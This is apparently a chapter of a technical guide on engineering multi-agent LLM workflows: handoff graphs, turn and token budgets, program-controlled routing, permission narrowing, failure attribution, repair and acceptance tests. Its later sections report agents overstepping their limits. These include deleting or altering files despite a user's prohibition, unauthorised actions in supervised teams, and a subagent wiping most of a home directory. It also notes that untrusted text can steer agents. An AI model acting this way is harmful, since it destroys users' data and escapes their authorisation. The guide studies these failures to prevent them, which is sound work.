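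A second reviewer can find some errors that the first misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up using the same planted errors, paired a fresh Claude review with one by a different model. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

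## Limiting routes, turns and permissions

The five agents that altered the orders file finished without the writer getting a turn. The program could have prevented this by allowing only certain handoffs and letting only the writer submit an answer. Rules like these add no model calls, but it is hard to choose ones that stop bad runs without also stopping good ones.

### From 20 routes to eight

Each of the five agents can hand off to any of the other four, which makes 20 possible routes. The number grows roughly with the square of the team's size, so a team of ten has 90. In *FSM Group Chat*, Kim and Sun give this growth as the reason for adding transition graphs to AutoGen, since more routes mean more ways to choose badly. The graph below keeps eight of the 20 routes for the shop manager's question about the March totals.

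| Agent | May hand off to | Fewest handoffs before the run can end |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Analyst | 2 |
| Analyst | Planner, data engineer, writer | 1 |
| Data engineer | Tester | 2 |
| Tester | Data engineer, writer | 1 |
| Writer | Analyst | 0, because it can submit |

A short search can check that every agent can reach the end. It marks the writer, then marks every agent with a route to a marked agent, and repeats until nothing changes. If the developer had left out the route from the tester to the writer, the search would never mark the tester or the data engineer, because each could hand off only to the other. Any run that reached them would continue until it hit a limit. Searching forwards from the planner finds agents that can never receive work, like the credit analyst in Microsoft's sample.

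The smaller graph is also much easier to test. A run that starts with the planner can make six handoffs in 21 different ways using the eight routes, compared with 4,096 if any agent can hand off to any other.

Limiting routes makes some useful handoffs indirect. A tester that finds a fault in the plan now needs three handoffs to reach the planner, through the writer and the analyst. In the earlier example about cancelled orders, the reviewer's direct handoff to the planner was the best decision of the run. It therefore makes sense to start with a fairly open graph, record which routes successful runs use, and check what each unused route was for before removing it. Every agent should also be able to pause the run and ask the user a question, in case none of its permitted successors can answer it.

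A run may never reach the end, even when a route exists, because the data engineer and the tester can pass work back and forth indefinitely. Removing the three return routes (analyst to planner, tester to data engineer and writer to analyst) would limit every run to four handoffs, but then no agent could fix work that failed a test. A graph with cycles also needs a turn limit. In the counting game from AG2's *FSM*, the graph allows only 24 of the 72 routes among nine agents, and the chat still has a limit of 20 rounds. The shortest run in which all nine agents speak takes 11 rounds, which leaves nine rounds for mistakes.

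### Restrictions in a prompt and in code

A developer can write a restriction into an agent's prompt or enforce it in code. Kim and Sun do both in an example where five agents count to 20. The code allows seven routes among the agents, and the agents' descriptions contain the rules for choosing among those routes. For instance, if the engineer's last number is a multiple of three, the executor speaks next.

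The printed run has 21 messages. In five of the 20 changes of speaker, only one agent was allowed to go next, and the model had to apply the written rules to the other 15. It seems to have made no mistakes, but it wasn't needed, because code can check whether a number is a multiple of three. It is better to give a model only the choices that need judgement, such as whether an objection concerns the plan or the code.

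A list of routes in a configuration file may not be enforced. EvoFabric's *Patterns and Best Practices* describes the list as a "soft constraint" by default. The list determines which agent names the handoff tool offers to the model, but if the model names any other registered agent, the program still makes the transfer.

EvoFabric also publishes code that enforces the list. When an agent names a forbidden successor, the code returns the turn to the same agent. It adds no explanation to the history, so the agent may well make the same call again. A developer who uses this code should add the reason for the refusal and the permitted names to the history, and count each refused transfer towards the turn limit.

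Defaults can also leave a workflow more open than its developer intended. If the developer supplies no list of transitions, EvoFabric and AG2 allow every agent to hand off to every other. AG2 accepts a list of either allowed or forbidden transitions. A list of allowed transitions is safer, because an agent added later gets no routes until the developer grants them. A developer can test whether a framework enforces its list by replacing the model with a stub that always requests a forbidden transfer.

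### Hard bounds and their defaults

A workflow can combine several kinds of limit. The table shows the documented defaults for the Python version of Strands Agents' handoff workflow, and the settings its *Lesson 12* uses for a team that debugs a payment service.

| Bound | What it is for | Default | Debugging team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total turns | Any long run | 20 | 10 |
| Total handoffs | Work that keeps changing hands | 20 | 10 |
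| Time per agent | One agent stuck on a tool or repeating its own calls | 300 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Time per run | Slow progress by the whole team | 900 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Repeated transfers | The same few agents passing work around | Off | At least two different agents in the last six turns |
| Tokens | Expensive turns | No setting listed | No setting listed |

The first agent acts without a handoff, so the twentieth turn comes after 19 handoffs. With both limits at 20, the handoff limit should therefore have no effect. The time limits can end a run sooner, because three agents that each take their full 300 seconds use up the time allowed for the whole run.

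The setting for repeated transfers in the debugging example probably won't catch the fault it is meant to catch. The program stops the run if the most recent turns include too few different agents. The example sets the minimum at two, so the check never stops two agents that keep returning work to each other. The example in the reference documentation is better because it requires at least three different agents in the last eight turns.

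That stricter setting can stop good runs. In the earlier example of a reviewer that accepts the coder's work a quarter of the time, about 32% of runs are unfinished after four cycles, and by then only two agents have taken the last eight turns. A loop through three agents, on the other hand, would go undetected. So when the pattern appears, it is better to check whether the work has changed than to end the run at once.

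Moving to the TypeScript edition of the same framework can remove the limits, because its turn and time limits are all infinite by default. The software prints a single warning if the developer sets neither a turn limit nor a time limit for the run. Even with a time limit, a tool that doesn't respond to the signal to stop can run past the deadline.

### Tokens and money

Turn limits don't control spending well, because one turn can include dozens of model calls. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells a case in which two of four research agents spent 11 days asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000. The system had no stopping conditions and no budget.

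Telling agents what their budget is sets only a soft limit. A hard limit needs a program that adds up the tokens after each call and refuses the next call once the total is too high. Since the program can count a call's tokens exactly only after the call returns, it can't stop the call that crosses the limit. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it.

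To avoid exceeding the budget, the program can estimate the maximum cost of each call and reserve that amount before making the call. Khan (2026) built such a system in *Token Budgets*, but its default estimates were four to six times the actual cost, so it could refuse funds to a run that would have stayed within budget. Hidden reasoning tokens make the maximum cost harder to predict, and Khan recommends relying on the provider's own controls for models that use them.

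Agents that work in parallel need one shared budget. If 10,000 tokens remain, two agents can both check the balance, find enough for an 8,000-token call and together use 16,000. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 agent frameworks and found this kind of fault in 11 reports. In a test, parallel agents with an unprotected counter exceeded their budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it when a lock let only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve part of it. Khan's cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the fault recurs but not how common it is. Group chats in which agents bid in parallel are exposed to the fault, which strict handoff workflows largely avoid.

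### Setting a limit from successful runs

The best guide to a turn limit is the length of runs that an independent check has accepted. A developer can run the workflow on real tasks with a generous limit, keep the accepted runs and note the longest. If later tasks are similar, the next accepted run is equally likely to hold any rank by length, so the chance that it is longer than all *n* earlier accepted runs is at most 1/(*n* + 1).

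A turn limit equal to the longest of 19 successful runs would cut off up to 5% of future successes on average. With 99 runs, it would cut off up to 1%. If the longest of those 99 took 17 turns, a limit of 20 would be reasonable. Different kinds of task need separate limits, since a refund that normally takes three turns shouldn't be able to loop for 20 just because an investigation sometimes needs that many.

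Runs collected under a turn limit can't show successes that would have taken more turns. If many accepted runs finish just below the limit, it is probably too low. The turn count must also cover the whole feedback path, including any turns after a run resumes from a pause.

Ye and Tan tested how tight limits affect token use and success rate. A coder and a reviewer worked on 70 programming problems, once with up to six rounds and no token limit, and once with three rounds, a budget of 50,000 tokens and regular updates on what remained. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference of five problems. That difference could easily be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

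The loss may have been real, but the limited team used only about a ninth as many tokens per solved problem. That tradeoff would suit routine work that a person can finish if the agents fail, but not work where each failure has serious consequences. The experiment changed the round limit, the budget and the prompts together, so it can't show which of them reduced token use.

### What to return at a limit

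A run that reaches a limit should return the last usable version of the work, marked as incomplete, along with the name of the limit, the open questions, and any actions that already took effect outside the program. Without a record of those actions, somebody who restarts a refund case might pay the customer twice.

The program that called the agents also has to detect when a run has hit its limit. In Strands Agents' Python edition, a run that exceeds its turn limit returns an ordinary result object with the status `FAILED`, while the TypeScript edition raises an error. A Python developer who doesn't check the status could send a customer unfinished work.

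Agents can use the last few turns better if they know the limit is near. Ye and Tan suggest a warning at 80% of any budget and a reserve of 10% to 15% for unexpected needs. With a limit of 20 turns, the program could warn the agents after turn 16 and reserve the last two turns for the writer, which would explain what the team had found. The program should make that final transfer itself, because an agent in the middle of a repair may ignore the warning.

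### Early evidence from state machines

Code can enforce limits that stop a run that has gone wrong, and it can also do some of the routing. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state only along defined transitions. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) organised a model's work this way. For database questions, the program started by listing the tables, then moved between states for exploring them, writing a query, checking the result and handling errors. Each state had its own short instructions. Simple rules chose most transitions, so an error message from the database always led to the error state. A counter limited the total number of transitions.

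The StateFlow paper compares its method with ReAct, a common design in which one agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. On 1,034 database tasks with GPT-3.5, ReAct solved 50.7% and StateFlow solved 63.7%. StateFlow cost about a fifth as much, mainly because its prompts were shorter. Rewriting ReAct's prompt to describe the better order of work raised its result to 57.7%. About half of the improvement therefore came from describing a better procedure, and the rest from StateFlow's other changes.

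StateFlow also did better than AutoGen's conversations between agents on 134 household tasks in a text game. It solved 83.3% of them, compared with 58.2% for two AutoGen agents and 67.7% for three, and cost less than half as much as either team. Code controlled the moves between StateFlow's states, but the model still chose its actions within each state, and some failures were loops in which it kept searching the same locations for an object.

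### A 2026 test of program control

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger and more recent evidence. Its system finds the causes of failures in a network of computer services. A program keeps a list of components to investigate, collects logs and other data for one component at a time, and gives them to a model. The model classifies the component as the cause of the fault, affected by a fault elsewhere, or healthy, unless the evidence is inconclusive. It can also suggest other components to examine.

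If the model changes its judgement of a component, the program puts that component's neighbours back on the list. In one example, a database that ran out of memory looked like the cause until evidence from its neighbours showed that a flash sale had caused the overload. Such revisions could create loops, so the program visits each component at most five times and examines at least two others between visits. If the model keeps changing its judgement of one component, the program records it as inconclusive.

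The researchers ran each system three times on each of 35 failures. The table shows the average share of true causes that each system found in at least two of the three runs. The third column shows the results for an ordinary ReAct agent that received the new system's procedure as a prompt, with no program to carry it out.

| Model | ReAct agent | Procedure in the prompt | Program control, no revisions | Full system |
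|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | Not reported | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 0% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 94.3% |

The prompt and the program described the same procedure, but following it from a prompt gave worse results than having no such procedure. Gemini still found 71.4% of causes in at least one of its three runs, so it could sometimes carry out the steps, but not consistently. This is the clearest evidence here that a long set of routing rules belongs in code.

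The benefit depends heavily on the model. The reported gain on a related measure averaged sevenfold, but it was about fourteenfold for GPT-OSS-120B and only 1.2-fold for Gemini, which already did well alone. Current models may therefore gain less. Program control also didn't always save money. GPT-5.1 read more than twice as many tokens under the full system, partly because the ReAct agent often stopped without finding the cause.

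These systems show that code can keep track of steps, revisits and stopping better than the tested models could. But none of them is a team of peers with a transition graph, so they don't show how much better such a team would do with eight routes than with 20.

### The flexibility that code removes

Program control depends on someone knowing how the work is structured. StateFlow needs a person who understands the task well enough to define its states. The system for diagnosing failures needs a map of the dependencies between services. Its model can add a missing connection that it finds in the logs, but the system would not be able to find a cause with no traceable link to the fault.

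In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) translated old business programs into Python with the same three models, prompts and tools, changing only whether code or the model chose the steps. Individual test results were almost the same, but code control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For one group of programs, it cut the cost of a successful translation from over $140 to about $40.

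But the share of translations that passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher under model control, depending on the model, probably because the model could choose a repair to suit each failure. Lwin and Kumar conclude that code control saves money without reducing quality, which slightly overstates the case for it. A team that faces days of manual work for each failed translation might prefer to pay for the extra attempts.

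Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a middle course in *LLM-as-Code*. They argue that the program should control every loop and stopping rule, while the model makes decisions inside them. For example, the program can ask the model which of four permitted stages should come next, check that the answer is one of the four, and count the step. Their agent for operating a computer solved 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps, while another agent on the same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The second figure comes from a public leaderboard, so the agents may differ in more than whether the program or the model controls the steps. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may still go better when the model controls them.

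For the orders file, code could require a test after every change and a final explanation from the writer. The analyst would still decide whether the problem needed a data engineer.

### Permissions across handoffs

The eight routes would not have protected the orders file, because the analyst could still hand off to the data engineer, which could still delete it. Routes limit which agent can act next, but what that agent can do depends on its permissions.

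Turns and permissions need separate checks, partly because agents read text that nobody on the team wrote, such as web pages, emails and customers' documents. In a group chat, that text enters the shared history and can influence who acts next. So the fact that an agent got a turn doesn't prove that the user wanted it to use its permissions. When one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent should not also get the sender's permissions.

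*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing an agent's authority at each delegation and rechecking authorisation at every privileged action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a summarising task, which should not inherit write permission. It describes this approach as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

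A large experiment suggests which check matters more. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks, with no attempt to mislead them, in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. For instance, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but wait for approval before faxing it.

| Design | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
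| Peers that hand off to one another | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors directing workers | 97.1% | 11.7% |

Peer teams' lower rate of unauthorised actions is a real advantage. They finished less work, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Among the supervised teams, unauthorised actions rose from 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three.

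Xu and colleagues then tested two defences. When the program compared every pending action with the user's original request, unauthorised actions fell for all six model configurations, and task completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a narrowing set of permissions down the chain with the work blocked up to 54.5% of the actions that the tasks required. Developers should therefore give each agent fixed, limited tools in advance and check its actions against the user's request. This also avoids relying on handoff messages, which Sun and colleagues found can weaken a prohibition.

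The data engineer could have had a tool that edits only a copy of the orders file. A program would have checked any attempt to delete from the original against the manager's message, found the prohibition and refused the deletion.

Irreversible actions need the user's approval, however short the run is. Before a deletion, payment or message to an outsider, the program should show the user the exact action and its target, and ask again if the target changes. Xu and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory with a single command. The agent had access to the whole file system, which the request had not authorised.

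## Testing and monitoring the workflow

Routes, limits and permissions restrict what agents can do, but agents can still choose badly among the allowed actions. A record of every turn helps a developer find the choice that made a run go wrong. To learn how often runs go wrong, the developer also needs test tasks with known outcomes.

### What to record on each turn

A transcript leaves out the options an agent didn't take and, in many frameworks, the exact context its model received. The program should record both. This is a possible record for turn 2 of the run that altered the orders file. The eight permitted routes apply, and the token counts are made up.

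| Field | Record for turn 2 |
|---|---|
| Active agent | Analyst |
| Possible successors | Planner, data engineer, writer |
| Choice | Data engineer |
| Context passed | The full text sent to the data engineer's model, including "Nine cancelled orders are inflating the March totals and need to come out." |
| Change in the task's state | Cause found; explanation to the manager still missing |
| Tokens | 3,100 read, 240 written |
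| Reason for stopping | None, because the run continued |

Changes to the task's state should be based on something the program can check, such as a changed file or a passing test. The program should also store the version of each model and prompt so that people can tell whether a fault appeared after an update.

### Routing errors and specialists' errors

Suppose the function for customer totals wrongly counts customer 1041's cancelled order in four runs. The result is the same each time, but the records point to different faults.

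| What the record contains | Fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer finds that the plan has no rule for cancelled orders, but can hand off only to the coder | Missing route | The transition graph |
| The reviewer can hand off to the planner or the coder, and picks the coder, which guesses | Routing error | The descriptions of the transfer tools |
| The planner writes the rule, but the coder's context doesn't contain it | Lost context | What the handoff passes on |
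| The coder's context contains the rule, but its code counts cancelled orders anyway | Specialist's error | The coder's instructions, tools or model |

A reviewer needs the list of possible successors to tell a missing route from a bad choice, and the exact context to tell whether the coder ignored a rule or never received it.

If the record doesn't make the cause clear, the developer can rerun the workflow from the handoff with one change, such as sending the objection to the planner instead of the coder. If the planner handles it well with the same context that led the coder to guess, the routing was probably at fault. Each version needs several trials because a model's output varies.

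Rerunning a workflow from an earlier step requires a fuller record. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores every model request and reply and every tool call and result, in order. To replay a run, the program restarts the workflow and supplies the recorded replies and results until it reaches the chosen step, then lets the models and tools run live. It stops if a request differs from the recorded one. The system in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2027) instead saves the workflow's whole state after every step, including the agents' memories, and keeps the working files. Replay doesn't reverse a payment or restore a customer's deleted file, so the developer should run it against test copies.

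### The Dynamic Interaction Graph

A person can read only a few traces, so a program has to monitor the rest. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Dynamic Interaction Graph, which a program builds and checks while the agents are working. The paper's agents have no fixed roles, act at the same time and can message anyone.

The graph has two kinds of node. An activation node is one period of work by one agent, with a start and an end time. An event node is one message or result, with the times when an agent created it and others received it. Arrows run from an activation to the events it creates, and from an event to the activations it triggers. Each new period of work gets its own node, so when two agents pass work back and forth, the chain of nodes gets longer without looping back.

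For each event it receives, an agent must choose to consume it, wait, reroute it to another agent or discard it. Consuming an event means acting on it and producing something new. Open work means events that agents still have to consume. Before the program delivers a new event, it runs these tests on the graph.

| Test | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits an answer while an open event has no path to the submission | Return the submission to that agent with a note of the open events |
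| Missing termination | No work is open, but no agent submits within a set time | Tell the agents that all the work is done |
| Deadlock | Work is open, but no agent becomes active within a set time | Send all agents a new message |
| Orphaned event | An event other than the submission has no recipient for longer than a set time | Return it to the agent that created it |
| Excessive rerouting | Agents forward an event more than a set number of times and none consumes it | Attach a warning to the event |

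The early-termination test checks whether R(t), the set of events open at time t, contains an event e with no path of arrows to the submission, e∞. A second test detects agents that solve the same subproblem twice, and a third detects agents that receive results from unrelated parts of the task.

Suppose the planner, coder and reviewer can all work at once and produce this trace.

| Event | Content | Created by | What the agents did with it |
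|---|---|---|---|
| e₀ | The request for a function | User | The planner consumed it |
| e₁ | "Write the function." | Planner | The coder consumed it |
| e₂ | "Find out whether cancelled orders count." | Planner | The reviewer sent it to the coder, the coder sent it back, and the reviewer sent it to the coder again, where it is waiting |
| e₃ | The finished function | Coder | The reviewer consumed it |
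| e∞ | The submission | Reviewer | |

A path runs from the request through e₁ and e₃ to the submission, but e₂ has no path to the submission because neither agent acted on the question. The early-termination test therefore blocks the submission. The agents also forwarded e₂ three times. With a limit of two, the rerouting test would have caught the problem at the third transfer, possibly before the coder had finished.

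Both tests check only the structure of the run, so the trace would have passed even if the coder had consumed the question along with e₁ and guessed the answer. The rerouting test would also miss the delivery and refund agents that keep handing the late parcel back to each other if each writes a new message, because every new message is a new event with a count of zero.

The tests need some changes for group chats and handoffs. In a group chat, every message goes to every agent, so a message that nobody acts on may not be unfinished work. A developer could instead keep a list of open questions and refuse any submission until the list is empty. In a strict handoff workflow, a deadlock test can check whether the agent in control is still active.

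### What the graph's repairs achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the repairs on two artificial tasks: a counting job that agents could split into independent pieces, and a research job whose stages they had to complete in order. Each agent could process only pieces up to a fixed size, and tools did the splitting, processing and merging, so the tests measured coordination more than skill. They measured error as the missing share of the job plus any excess in the submitted answer.

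The researchers ran ten settings, each ten times with repairs and ten times without. The table gives six of them.

| Setting | Mean error without repairs | Mean error with repairs | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 6 equal agents, load of 6,000 | 0.100 | 0.017 | +13% |
| Counting, 6 equal agents, load of 12,000 | 0.850 | 0.775 | +2% |
| Counting, 4 equal agents, load of 8,000 | 0.688 | 0.588 | +41% |
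| Counting, 4 unequal agents, load of 2,222 | 0.735 | 0.533 | +30% |
| Counting, 6 unequal agents, load of 222,222 | 0.847 | 0.568 | +35% |
| Research, 4 equal agents | 0.50 | 0.28 | −28% |

The fall in mean error from 0.100 to 0.017 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), as the standard deviations were 0.249 and 0.050. Each agent could process a sixth of that job, so errors may have come in sixths. If they did, only one pattern fits the published figures without repairs: eight perfect runs, one with an error of a sixth and one with an error of five-sixths. With repairs, nine runs were perfect and one had an error of a sixth. Nearly all of the improvement would then come from the one run with an error of five-sixths.

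With repairs, the error fell significantly in only three of the ten settings. In all three, the load was twice what the agents could process in one pass, and the mean error still stayed above 0.5. Runs with repairs took longer in eight settings, by up to 58%.

Repairs also increased the number of detected failures, for instance from 2.6 to 9.1 per run with four equal agents and a load of 8,000. Yang and colleagues explain that repaired runs last longer, which exposes more faults. Teams should therefore judge repairs by the final results, not by the number of detected failures.

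In a separate case, 20 agents shared a counting job with a load of 100,000. They produced no result in 120 seconds without repairs, but gave a valid answer within 70 seconds with them, using 92 calls. Before they answered, the program had detected four early terminations, one missing termination, one orphaned event and eight cases of repeated work. This single example shows that the method can run with 20 agents, but not how often it helps.

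### Finding the agent and step responsible

After a run fails, a model can use the log to identify the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as how often the model identifies the exact step, and agent accuracy as how often it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run.

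*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. It has 126 short failed runs, averaging about nine steps, and 58 long ones, averaging about 52. The paper tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares those methods with its own, which traces how an error spreads and then checks whether correcting a step would have saved the run. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to turn the log into a graph and another to search it. The table gives step accuracy when the model isn't given the right answer to the task.

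| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| One step at a time (2025) | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| Repeated halving (2025) | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 55.2% | 29.3% |

On short runs, the 2025 methods did no better than chance. Much of the progress since then comes from better models. When Bakish and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the whole log, it found the right step in 46.4% of short runs, and their graph added about nine percentage points to that.

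Better records helped weaker models much more than stronger ones. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, which takes a few lines of code, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on short runs from 20.6% to 48.4%.

Finding the step that caused a failure is still difficult in long runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following handoffs and recurring names and numbers to select the steps worth reading. On 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, this method named the exact step in at most 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%. It used about 22,000 tokens per run, compared with about 52,000 when a model was given the whole log. In the same paper's tests on the long Who&When runs, an older method, RAFFLES, reached 36.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the model was given the right answer to each task.

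High scores on artificial faults may not carry over to real ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on labelled failures. The program found 88.5% of the faults that researchers had deliberately inserted into runs, but only 27.1% and 37.5% of those in two sets of natural failures. It also depended on having trained on similar software. On inserted faults in agent frameworks that were new to it, it scored 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always picking the last step.

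Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as the cause. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing with Insights* that Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while their method looks for the mistake that most damaged the result. In the orders-file run, one reader might blame the planner for softening the prohibition and another might blame the analyst for dropping it, but a developer would want to fix both.

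At this level of accuracy, attribution is useful for deciding which steps to read first. On one of the natural sets, the program by Duan and colleagues included the right step among its top three choices in 77.8% of cases, compared with 34.6% for random choice. But a team that rewrote an agent's prompt based only on the top choice would often change the wrong agent.

### Repairing a run or starting again

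After a run fails, the program can start again or return to an earlier step with some advice. Luan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 536 failed web tasks from AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. In the second approach, rules and a model judge checked each new step for signs of trouble, such as a broken constraint, repetition without progress or an unresolved error. When a step looked suspicious enough, the program replayed the run to that point, added an instruction about the problem and continued.

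| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a suspicious step, with advice | 1 | 20.15% |
| Start again | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after the agents reflect on their answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Return to a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Return to the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

Returning to an earlier step helped little by itself. The gain came from choosing the step, from the advice or from both, but the experiment can't separate them. The table counts attempts, not model calls, so it leaves out the calls used to check every step. All the tasks had failed before, so the results don't show how often the same checks would disrupt a run that was going well.

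These tasks were also unusually hard for the agents, which had failed 536 of the first 600 runs. If a workflow has a 2% chance of completing a task, at least one of three fresh starts will succeed about 6% of the time, but if the chance is 80%, one fresh start will usually be enough. Starting again is therefore a sensible first response to an occasional failure if the run is cheap and has changed nothing outside the program.

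A fault may remain even if a second run succeeds. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, with the models set to vary their output as little as possible, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. In one rerun of a failed task, the agents gave the accepted answer to a question about snow in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but they still lacked the weather data and relied on general patterns.

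Lu and Zhang tested repair on workflows with direct handoffs. Their program tries several repairs from different saved steps, runs each for only four steps and uses a model to judge which to continue. With GPT-5.4-mini, it repaired 19 of 49 failures, raising the share of 66 research tasks solved from 25.8% to 54.5%. It used about 1.1 million tokens per failed run. They didn't compare it with starting again, so using the same tokens on fresh runs might have worked as well.

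### An acceptance test

A workflow that works on ordinary requests may still handle problems badly, so an acceptance test should deliberately include them. These cases suit the customer-support team with a delivery agent and a refund agent.

| Case | Example | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task | A customer wants a refund for a parcel that the tracking page lists as lost | One refund of the right amount |
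| Ambiguous ownership | The parcel is ten days late but still in transit | An agent settles the case under a written rule or asks a person, after no more than two handoffs |
| Impossible task | The customer wants a refund for an order that doesn't exist | No refund, and an explanation to the customer |
| Failed tool | The refund tool makes the payment but returns an error | The agents check the payment record before trying again, and the customer gets one refund |
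| Unavailable agent | The refund agent's model doesn't respond | The program passes the case to a person within the time limit and tells the customer |

The tests should also include a version of the failed tool that reports success but pays nothing, like the broken conveyor in the simulated factory. An agent that accepts the false report will tell the customer that the money is on its way, so the test program should check the payment records to decide whether a run passed.

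Saved runs make these faults easier to set up. Bi and colleagues took successful runs, inserted faults such as looping or stopping too early, and checked the results by hand. A developer can likewise replay a good run up to the refund call, replace the tool's reply with an error and let the agents continue.

The team should set the pass criteria before it sees any results. For 300 normal tasks and 60 of each other case, reasonable criteria would be:

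- No run makes a payment twice or takes an action that the user hasn't authorised.
- Every run ends within its limits and records the correct reason for stopping.
- No normal run contains a loop, which here means that the case returns to an agent twice with no change in the task's state.
- At least 285 of the 300 normal tasks end with the right result, and the workflow solves more of them than a single agent does.
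- At least 57 runs of each other case reach the required outcome.

The number of test runs and the required pass rate should depend on how serious a failure would be. With 57 passes out of 60, the true success rate could still be as low as about 88%, which may be acceptable for handling late parcels but not for medical referrals.

### What 300 runs without a loop establish

If a workflow loops in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no loop in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a test shows no loops in *n* runs, the highest loop rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 300 runs, that rate is 0.99%.

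| Runs without a loop | Highest loop rate still consistent with the test |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A service that handles 10,000 cases a month could therefore pass this test and still have about 100 loops a month. The hard limits have to stay in place even after a clean test. Checking the source code for missing limits can also reveal loops that no test triggered.

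The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Thirty tasks repeated ten times each don't count as 300 independent runs, because a task that causes a loop once may well cause one every time. In the worst case, they give no more information than 30 runs, and the loop rate could be as high as 9.5%. Cases with deliberate faults don't count towards the 300 either, because such faults are much more common in the test than in real use.

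If one loop occurs, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Repeating only the failed run until it passes would hide the problem. The team should find the cause, fix it and test the new version on 300 fresh tasks. They should also run a new test after changing the model or prompt.

### Monitoring after release

Records from real runs can show whether the workflow still behaves as it did in testing. Useful daily figures are the share of runs that end for each reason, the number of handoffs per run, how often an agent returns work to its sender, and the number of tokens used per finished task.

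An alarm needs a threshold that allows for chance. Suppose 1% of runs normally hit a limit and the workflow handles 300 runs a day. It will average three such runs a day, but by chance alone it will have eight or more on about one day in 85, so an alarm set at eight would go off falsely about four times a year. An alarm set at five would go off falsely on nearly one day in five, and people would soon ignore it.

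The run that altered the orders file finished normally after six turns, so none of these figures would have shown a problem. A person should also read a random sample of finished runs each week and compare the results with the original requests. Each new kind of failure should become a case in the acceptance test.
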